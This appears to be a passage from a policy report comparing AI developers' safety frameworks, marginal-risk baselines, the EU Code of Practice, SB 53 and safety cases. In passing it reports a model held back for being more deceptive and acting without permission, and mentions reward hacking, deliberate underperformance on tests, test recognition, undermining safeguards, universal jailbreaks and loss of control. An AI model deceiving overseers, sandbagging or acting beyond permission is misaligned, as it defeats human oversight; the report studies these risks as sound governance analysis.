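Mitigations can require more than extra computing. OpenAI acknowledged that stricter security for its research had caused significant costs and delays. Filtering adds computing once, during training, while classifiers add it every time somebody uses the model. If running a model over its lifetime takes three times as much computing as training it did, classifiers that add 1% to the running total will use the equivalent of 3% of the training computing, compared with less than 1% for filtering. Neither figure includes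 the documents that the filter discarded or the harmless requests that the classifiers refused.

### From test results to expected harm

Before these results came out, researchers had to rank mitigations mostly by opinion. In 2024, Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts about mitigations for general-purpose AI. A survey can cover measures that are hard to test in an experiment, such as sharing information about incidents. But it only records what experts believe, and they may agree because they share a mistaken threat model.

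In a small test of expert judgement, Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas did not improve the results. This finding only covers training methods for small models, where ideas are easy to try, whereas nobody can try 150 ways of regulating access to a model and keep the best.

Quantitative risk models are meant to connect a safeguard's test results to the harm it would prevent. Sharma and colleagues included a simple one for a weapon that takes many steps to make, assuming that an attacker gets a detailed answer to 60% of the necessary questions and partial information for the rest. If only detailed answers were useful, an attacker would complete a ten-step process about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰) and a twenty-step process about 0.004% of the time, so a safeguard that fails on most questions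 could still prevent nearly all the harm.

That calculation holds only if the steps are independent. If a trick that works on one question tends to work on the others, the attacker's chance could be as high as 60%. This is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues describe their model as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from several kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then for attackers who use it. The estimates depend partly on how well AI systems do on hacking benchmarks. A Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of connected events, combines these estimates into a figure for expected harm.

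An analyst could use the same kind of model to compare safeguards by running it once with each. The hard part is predicting how attackers would respond. If a safeguard halves the chance that an AI model will write a convincing fake email, expected harm falls by half only if attackers have no other way to get one. If they can write the email themselves or use another company's AI model, the safeguard would prevent very little harm despite scoring well in tests.

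### Why there is no overall ranking

Ranking all these results in one table could mislead, because even numbers with the same name can mean different things. In Sharma and colleagues' study, attacks on a model with ordinary safety training succeeded 14% of the time with one set of prompts and 86% with another. The second test also used a slightly different version of the model and different scoring, but the prompts are probably the main reason for the gap. People had written the first set to get past classifiers, often by toning down the question until it no longer asked for much that was harmful. A developer who compared 14% for one safeguard with 86% for another would mostly be comparing the attacks used to test them.

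The threats differ even more. An improvement on a test for flattery can't be compared with an improvement on a test for weapons knowledge until somebody decides how much harm each problem causes. Even when two mitigations protect against the same threat, as filtering and circuit breaking do, neither is always better. An attacker can defeat circuit breaking by retraining the model, and can defeat filtering by giving the model a biology paper.

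The people who build a safeguard usually test it too. Cunningham and colleagues all worked at Anthropic, and OpenAI helped to test its own training method. O'Brien and colleagues had no product to sell, but they built their filter and also chose and tuned the attacks on it. Those attacks were of known kinds, and the team warns that better ones might well succeed. A team that has spent months on a safeguard will know which attacks it was built to stop, and may not think of others.

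Outsiders could fix part of this by testing several safeguards on one model, with the same attackers, budget and limit on wrongful refusals. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, which makes such a test possible for open-weight safeguards. To test classifiers and monitoring, outsiders would need access that only the companies can give.

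## Should the behaviour of competitors lower the bar?

A rival's weak safeguards can sometimes justify dropping a particular safeguard, but they can't show that a model is safe enough to release. If every company compares its model with the riskiest one on the market, each can truthfully claim to add almost no risk while together they add a lot.

### One model, three baselines

Because marginal risk counts only what a release adds, it depends on what the company assumes would exist without the release. Suppose a company wants to release a model with only light safeguards against hackers. It will accept at most one additional serious cyberattack per year, and it expects ten such attacks per year once the model is available. (The numbers are invented.)

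| Best tool attackers would have without the release | Attacks per year without it | Attacks the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software | 2 | 8 |
| The company's previous model | 6 | 4 |
| A rival's poorly protected model | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The release meets the limit only if the company uses the rival's model as the baseline. The released model and the total of ten attacks are the same in every row.

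The rival can do the same calculation. Once the new model is available, withdrawing the rival's model would prevent no attacks, because attackers would use the new one. By this method, the rival's model adds no attacks and the company's adds 0.2 per year. But if neither had released its model, there would be six attacks per year instead of ten. The two calculations together account for only 0.2 of the four extra attacks.

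*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

Williams and colleagues at GovAI think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and usually easier to estimate than total risk, but they object to using a competitor as the baseline. An airline, they argue, could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers. They do find similar reasoning in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

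### What company policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model was critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet that definition.

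The clauses of three companies differ in what a rival's behaviour can change:

| Company and version | What weaker protection elsewhere can affect | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires for the dangerous capability | OpenAI confirms the facts, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended security against theft of a model | The model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
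| Anthropic, July 2026 | The decision to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Anthropic explains the comparison and admits when the absolute risk is significant |

OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, also rules out deployment while the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, so OpenAI could not justify deployment under it by citing a rival's weak safeguards alone. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy that contains the competitor clause.

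Anthropic has changed its position several times. In 2023, it would loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. By October 2024, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from its safety recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

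If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

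Under the same policy, competitors can also raise the bar. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying its own models if necessary. It defines a highly capable model as one that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The promise gives companies a reason to show one another that their safeguards work, but it does not apply if even one such competitor lacks a strong argument.

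### The case for taking rivals into account

In the hacking example, strict safeguards would make the new model useless to attackers, but they would still have the rival's model, so the safeguards would prevent only 0.2 attacks per year. Engineers might prevent more by helping hospitals repair their software.

Anthropic makes the broader argument that if careful developers pause development to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Whether a company should pause alone depends partly on how rivals would respond, but the argument about safeguards can be tested more directly.

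Suppose three companies each face 1,000 attempted attacks per year. Two have filters that miss 1% of attempts, and the third has a filter that misses 10%. The two careful companies then loosen their filters until they miss 9%, which still leaves them more protective than the third. The effect depends on how many of their attackers were already using the weakest model instead:

| Share of the careful companies' attackers who switch | Successful attempts before | After |
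|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 280 |
| Half | 210 | 290 |
| All | 300 | 300 |

If all the attackers switch, loosening the filters makes no difference. If none do, successful attempts more than double.

Williams and colleagues doubt that every attacker would switch to the most dangerous model. Attackers may not know which model that is, or may find it hard to use, particularly if they have to run it on their own computers. They may also do better with two models than with either alone, because the models have different strengths. In that case, loosening the filters on a second model could increase the harm even if every attacker already used the first.

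The argument is even weaker for accidents. A user who receives dangerous medical advice wasn't looking for the least protected model, so a rival's mistakes don't reduce the harm from the company's own, and weakening the safeguards exposes more people to that harm.

The risk of losing control also adds up across developers. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could roughly double the chance. If the models can help each other, the total risk could exceed the sum of the separate risks.

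### Judging a rival's safeguards

A company that uses a competitor as the baseline has to know what the competitor's model can do and how well it is protected. Even the company's own models can be hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

Rivals may keep their safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a model can't see everything behind its answers. A company may also overrate its own safeguards or underrate a competitor's. AI companies have sometimes tested one another's models, which helps, but Williams and colleagues found no safety framework that explained how a company would compare its safeguards with a competitor's.

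In the hacking example, suppose there is a 25% chance that the rival's safeguards are much better than they look, so that without the company's new model, attackers would have nothing better than its previous one. The expected number of added attacks is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 4, or 1.15, which is above the limit. To stay within the limit, the company has to be at least 79% sure that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems.

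If a company examines ten competitors and uses the one that seems least protected, it may well have picked the one it misjudged most.

### How small changes add up

Small increases in risk can accumulate across companies as well as across versions of one model. Suppose the chance of a serious AI incident somewhere in the industry is 1% per year. Three companies weaken their safeguards in turn, and each allows itself to raise the current industry-wide risk by up to 8%, an increase it considers too small to matter.

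| Decisions so far | Industry-wide risk per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.08% |
| 3 | 1.26% |
| 6 | 1.59% |
| 9 | 2.00% |
| 12 | 2.52% |

After four decisions by each company, the risk is two and a half times as high, although nobody has broken the 8% rule.

If all three measured from the original 1%, the total could not exceed 1.08%. But the first company to act could use the whole allowance, so the others would have reason to hurry. Somebody would have to divide the allowance among them, which is hard to arrange without a regulator.

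Standards can also fall suddenly if, as Williams and colleagues worry, one careless company causes several others to weaken their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this risk, because OpenAI couldn't become the new worst example. But OpenAI could still follow if the worst company weakened its safeguards again.

A rise in total risk would be easier to notice if companies stated how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on this, and none reached 25%. It also warns that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards together.

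Another response to competitive pressure is to impose the same requirement on everyone. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна), OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. One aim was to avoid putting careful companies at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI's competitor clause addresses the same problem, but this proposal would do so by raising the standard for careless companies.

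### The European rule

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets conditions for both the new model and the baseline it is compared with. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" only by comparing it with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm).

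The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- Its developer has completed the Code's full risk process, judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the company's own models.
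- There are no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

The developer must then show that the new model creates no materially different route to the harm and scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. There must also be no known difference in the model or its safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk.

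These conditions would exclude most comparisons with a careless rival. A company rarely knows enough about a competitor's private model, and if it knows that the safeguards are poor, it has reason to think the risk is unacceptable. The Code also makes it harder for small increases in risk to add up over successive comparisons. A model that skipped outside testing because of a comparison seems not to have completed the full process, so its developer would have to go back to an earlier model for the next comparison.

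The exception for older models is less strict, because it doesn't require anyone to have shown that those models were safe enough. But an old model is a poor reference for a more capable new one, which would probably score higher on the benchmarks. The rule therefore seems best suited to minor updates and smaller models.

Williams and colleagues think the Code allows developers to compare their models with open models when assessing security against theft, but find it less clear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for other risks. The distinction makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

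### Baselines that can support a release

A company can support a release by comparing the risk with that in a world without AI, if it can defend its limit on the added risk. It can also compare the model with the tools available at a fixed date, so that a competitor's new release doesn't change the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for help with novel weapons.

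OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the world of 2021, to decide whether a model is dangerous, but may consider a competitor's behaviour when deciding how strong the model's safeguards must be. These rules are consistent because they apply to different decisions, but they mean that OpenAI could weaken a model's safeguards without calling the model any less dangerous. The comparison with 2021 shows how much risk AI has added, but not how much of that risk one company could prevent by withholding its model, because doing so would not bring back the world of 2021.

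A company can use its previous model as the baseline if that model passed a full assessment and people will use the new one in much the same way. The number of users matters too. If both models cause one serious accident per million users, replacing a model that has 10 million users with one that has 100 million raises the expected number of accidents from 10 to 100, even though the risk to each user is the same.

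A competitor's model can support only the narrower claim that a particular safeguard against misuse would prevent little harm. This claim is most plausible when attackers already know how to use the competitor's model and anyone can download it, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that makes this claim still has to decide whether its own release is acceptable given the total risk. If the competitor offers its model only through its own servers, the competitor could quickly repair its safeguards, and the company would then have to restore the safeguard it had dropped. OpenAI's published conditions do not require it to restore safeguards in that case.

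## What do company policies and laws ask developers to show?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each promised not to release a dangerously capable model until they have judged its safeguards adequate. Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice make a similar promise. In all three cases, the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy and California's SB 53 rely more on disclosure. None of these texts requires a developer to report the mitigations it considered and rejected.

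OpenAI has also begun to apply safety cases before release. Its guidelines dated 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

| Text | What the developer has to claim | Acceptance criterion | Report rejected mitigations? | Who reviews | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
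| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | How much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it | None fixed in advance | No | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outsiders in some cases | Anthropic decides, except in two competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The risks are down to a manageable level | "Manageable" | No | An internal governance body | No external launch |
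| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | "Sufficiently" | No | Internal advisory group, then leadership; a board committee oversees | No deployment |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | An evidence-based argument about the risk of a training run | Left to the reviewers | No | Several senior leaders | Any of them can veto the run |
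| European Code of Practice, July 2025 | Each large-scale risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable | The developer's own risk tiers, with a safety margin | No | Outside evaluators in most cases; the EU's AI Office receives a report | The developer may not proceed |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | No claim of safety; the developer describes its approach and summarises its assessments | The developer's own thresholds | No | No compulsory outside review | No ban on release; fines for breaking its own framework |

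### What the developer has to claim

OpenAI's release standard in effect requires an argument that safeguards are sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, needs such safeguards during development too. A group of internal safety leaders assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is "safe enough to deploy".

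OpenAI promises only to reduce the risk "sufficiently", whereas a British plant operator must reduce it as far as they reasonably can. OpenAI's advisers could therefore approve a model even if a cheap extra filter would halve the remaining risk.

The standard also covers only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In 2025, OpenAI was still researching others, including deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a report that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither behavior is a tracked capability, so OpenAI seems to apply some release standards outside the framework's categories.

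Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" openly. Under its September 2025 framework, it reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level, meaning that the model could cause severe harm without mitigations. When it announced the framework, the company described detailed analyses showing "how risks have been reduced to manageable levels". It also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It is unclear how its published safety cases relate to these reviews, since external reviewers of its safety case on scheming couldn't tell whether it had supported a decision.

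In each risk report, Anthropic has to analyse the risk that remains from each threat after its mitigations, assess the overall risk, and say whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. It doesn't have to conclude that the risk is below a limit.

Anthropic's risk-benefit determination compares having the model with not having it. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 8 units and causes expected harm worth 5. Anthropic could truthfully write that the benefits justify the risk. If a stricter filter would reduce the harm to 1 and the benefits to 7.5, the net gain would rise from 3 to 6.5. The company ought to use that filter, but it could complete the determination without mentioning the filter.

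Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry argue that their systems are safe enough. Once AI systems can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For systems that could automate AI research, the argument would also have to cover malicious employees with the highest level of access, and Anthropic wants controls that apply even to the chief executive.

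Anthropic's own plan for that stage consists mostly of tasks. The company will log its critical AI development activities, look for problems in the logs, assess Claude's behaviour, improve its red team and publish what it finds. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the strong argument. But its risk reports must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards, so readers should at least find out if it falls short.

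An earlier version of the policy put more weight on showing that a model was safe. From October 2024, it required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the dangerous capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence and had to use assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised sabotage risk reports for its more capable models so that it would not rely solely on those assessments. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy around risk reports.

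OpenAI's training guidelines use the term "safety case" in a slightly weaker sense than usual. The company defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", which need not conclude that the risk is low enough. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and expects it to be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It thinks structured safety documentation "should be required" before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and ideally this documentation would reach the level of a safety case.

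The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the practices that such a document would cover:

- Engineers avoid rewarding a model for "reward hacks", in which it scores well by exploiting a flaw in the task.
- Automated graders don't see the model's reasoning, so the model has less reason to disguise it.
- Developers track how often the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
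- Red teams attack the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model works) using versions of the model saved during training.
- Developers store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

These are mostly sensible precautions, but following good practice doesn't establish that a run is safe, as Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

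OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers those later stages. By then the company had "introduced new processes such as safety cases" and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. At each stage, staff evaluate whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The evidence for sufficiency changes as the model progresses. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more.

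### How much risk is acceptable?

None of these texts gives a maximum probability of catastrophe. SB 53 does define the size of the harm, covering a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition is more than Google DeepMind's case against scheming gave its reviewers. But the law lets the developer decide what probability is acceptable. If a company published a framework that tolerated a 5% yearly chance of such an incident, SB 53 would not forbid it from releasing the model.

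The European Code has the most detailed rule. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The developer then explains which tiers it would accept and why, and adds a safety margin to allow for errors in its assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities and weaknesses in its mitigations.

Suppose a developer decides that the risk of cyberattack becomes unacceptable when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 40%. The developer adds 6 percentage points because customers may find better ways of prompting the model, and 3 because its own testers may have missed some. The total is 49%, so it judges the risk acceptable. A more cautious developer might add 8 and 5 points to the same test result, reach 53%, and judge the risk unacceptable.

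The Code requires an appropriate margin but doesn't specify its size. The developer must justify its choice, which gives the AI Office something specific that is easier to dispute than the word "manageable". For example, a regulator could ask why 3 points were enough to allow for missed techniques if independent testers had added 10 points to the previous model's score.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes that developers show adequate safeguards at each capability threshold. This depends on companies agreeing where the thresholds lie. Altman and Brockman also call for common limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours thresholds based on perplexity, used alongside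 other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A lower value is better. A model that gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive pieces has a perplexity of 4.

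Companies can't directly compare these values, partly because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give the next word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single piece and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4. The second looks far better even though their predictions are equally good. Researchers can correct for this by measuring per character, but the companies would also have to use the same test text and make sure no model had trained on it.

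The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. He also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. OpenAI has published its own values, but outsiders can't verify them because it calculated them with internal code.

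Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot. The most important is probably the definition of "adequate" safeguards. OpenAI also doesn't say who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do. If an outside body decided whether each demonstration had succeeded, this would be a real sufficiency requirement. If developers judged their own demonstrations, the main change would be that they all had to make them at the same point. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could supply some of the missing definitions.

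### Who checks the claim?

Under the companies' own policies, insiders make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the safety group's recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it.

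OpenAI's training guidelines give this power to more people. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家) says that several senior people, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review a run's safety case, and that each should be able to veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a personal reason to take it seriously.

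Giving several reviewers a veto adds little protection if they all rely on the same faulty summary of the evidence. Vetoes are most useful when reviewers have different information, or at least different concerns.

OpenAI's November post is less definite about who has to approve a model. OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage but writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so a decision could be made without the group seeing it.

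Anthropic has detailed rules for outside review of its risk reports. Review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the published version also omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

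Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They assess the reasoning, the redactions and whether the report contains enough information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic then has a week to send it to the reviewers, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The review could influence the company's next decision, but it will often come too late for the current one. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

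GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Reviewers can only judge what the company tells them, unless they can run their own tests or interview its staff.

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring audits in its SB 315. An audit's value depends on what the auditor has to check. Suppose a company runs all ten of the dangerous-capability tests it promised, but none covers the most likely route to harm. An auditor who checks only compliance would find nothing wrong. The auditor should find a serious fault if also asked to check whether the tests are adequate, but that is much harder because nobody has agreed on what an adequate assessment contains. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

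### What follows if the claim fails?

Under the European Code, a developer may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it has to strengthen its mitigations, restrict or withdraw the model, or keep it off the market. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is law. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

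Companies' commitments to halt used to be more uniform. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison, found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development and deployment if mitigations were inadequate. Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models but can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It remains free to pause at other times.

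OpenAI's rule may soon change because the company is rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that much of the text dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December, and OpenAI has kept using the old levels. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human direction, the model can find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them.

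OpenAI can release a model that it rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI released in November to a small group of vetted customers. This limited release is sensible because the same abilities help defenders repair their software. The rating measures what the model can do, not how much risk remains after vetting, so anyone judging whether OpenAI had met its own standard would need its evidence that the vetting works.

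California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" matters such as assessing catastrophic risks and applying mitigations. Developers in the state can still release a model without showing that it is safe enough. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. If a company writes in its framework that it won't release a model above a certain level of risk, that promise becomes legally enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The company can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

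Developers have kept their most ambitious commitments somewhat apart from these legal documents. When OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The Frontier Governance Framework covers models OpenAI has deployed externally and some internal uses where a model might evade oversight. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents and calls its main policy voluntary. California may therefore find it harder to enforce the promises in the main policies, though a company that broke them could still be accused of misleading the public about its risks.

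New York came closer to requiring sufficient safety. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, instead follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks. Under the earlier version, a court might have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, much as the English court did in the 1949 coal mine case. Developers would have been less certain in advance of what the law required, but someone other than the developer would have set the standard.

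OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would put the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law, according to Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane presents the measures as steps towards a common baseline. He is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, so his support is also a company position. A federal law that only copied California's would extend disclosure requirements to the whole country but still leave each developer to decide how much risk to accept.

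### Reporting the alternatives

A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing how it applies mitigations, without explaining why it chose them. The European Code goes further and requires "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, along with the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But a developer can justify the remaining risk without listing the safeguards it rejected.

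Suppose the company that had to choose between classifiers, alignment training and vetted access chose classifiers. It could report their test results and the remaining risk of misuse. A regulator might never learn that the company had estimated a lower overall risk for vetted access but rejected it to avoid losing customers.

Two parts of Anthropic's policy come close to requiring such a comparison. Outside reviewers must recommend further ways to reduce the risks, so they may suggest a safeguard that the company rejected. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's mitigation if it has strong evidence that the mitigation is much better than its own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. This promise resembles the British test of reasonable practicability because it weighs a specific improvement against its cost. But it applies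 only after a competitor has adopted the better mitigation, and Anthropic need not delay a release to catch up.

A list of rejected mitigations needn't be long. For each serious option, the developer could state the estimated risk, the cost, why it rejected the option and what would change its mind. An auditor could then check whether the developer had considered the obvious alternatives, even if nobody could yet say how much risk was tolerable.

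Companies could reasonably object that a public list might show attackers which defences are missing. The list would also help victims' lawyers if a rejected safeguard would have prevented a disaster, so a cautious company might write down fewer of the options it considers. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping the list confidential and treating a documented, reasonable rejection as evidence of care. Anthropic already shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so it could try including such a list in those reports before any law required one.

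## Should a developer stop when it cannot show that a system is safe enough?

A company that compares its mitigations will always find a best one, even when all of them are unacceptable. In the earlier example, vetted access came out best although it left more than four times the acceptable risk. A company that has to show its risk is below a limit can at least conclude that it should stop. But if its rivals carry on, it may ignore that conclusion, raise the limit, or persuade itself that its model is less capable than it is.

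For more than two years, Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, it withdrew the promise.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 listed the safeguards the company would need at each level of capability. The company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for it were ready. The new version keeps the existing safeguards but drops that promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite according to GovAI, has defended it at length.

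His strongest argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. In February 2026, shortly before the policy changed, Anthropic relied on admittedly subjective assessments to place Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold for automating AI research. Nobody has shown that the pledge influenced that conclusion, but it is hard for a company to reach an unwelcome conclusion from subjective evidence when doing so could halt its business.

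Karnofsky also thinks some of the safeguards were out of reach, because the strictest security standards aren't currently possible. The pledge seems to have worked better when the goal was achievable. Anthropic's researchers prioritized constitutional classifiers largely because the policy required models that resist jailbreaks. The next goals, such as stopping government-backed thieves, were so daunting that they created much less urgency.

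Failing to show that a model is safe is also far from showing that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite running a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position would have little evidence of danger to show a government. Supporters of the change expect that the company would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

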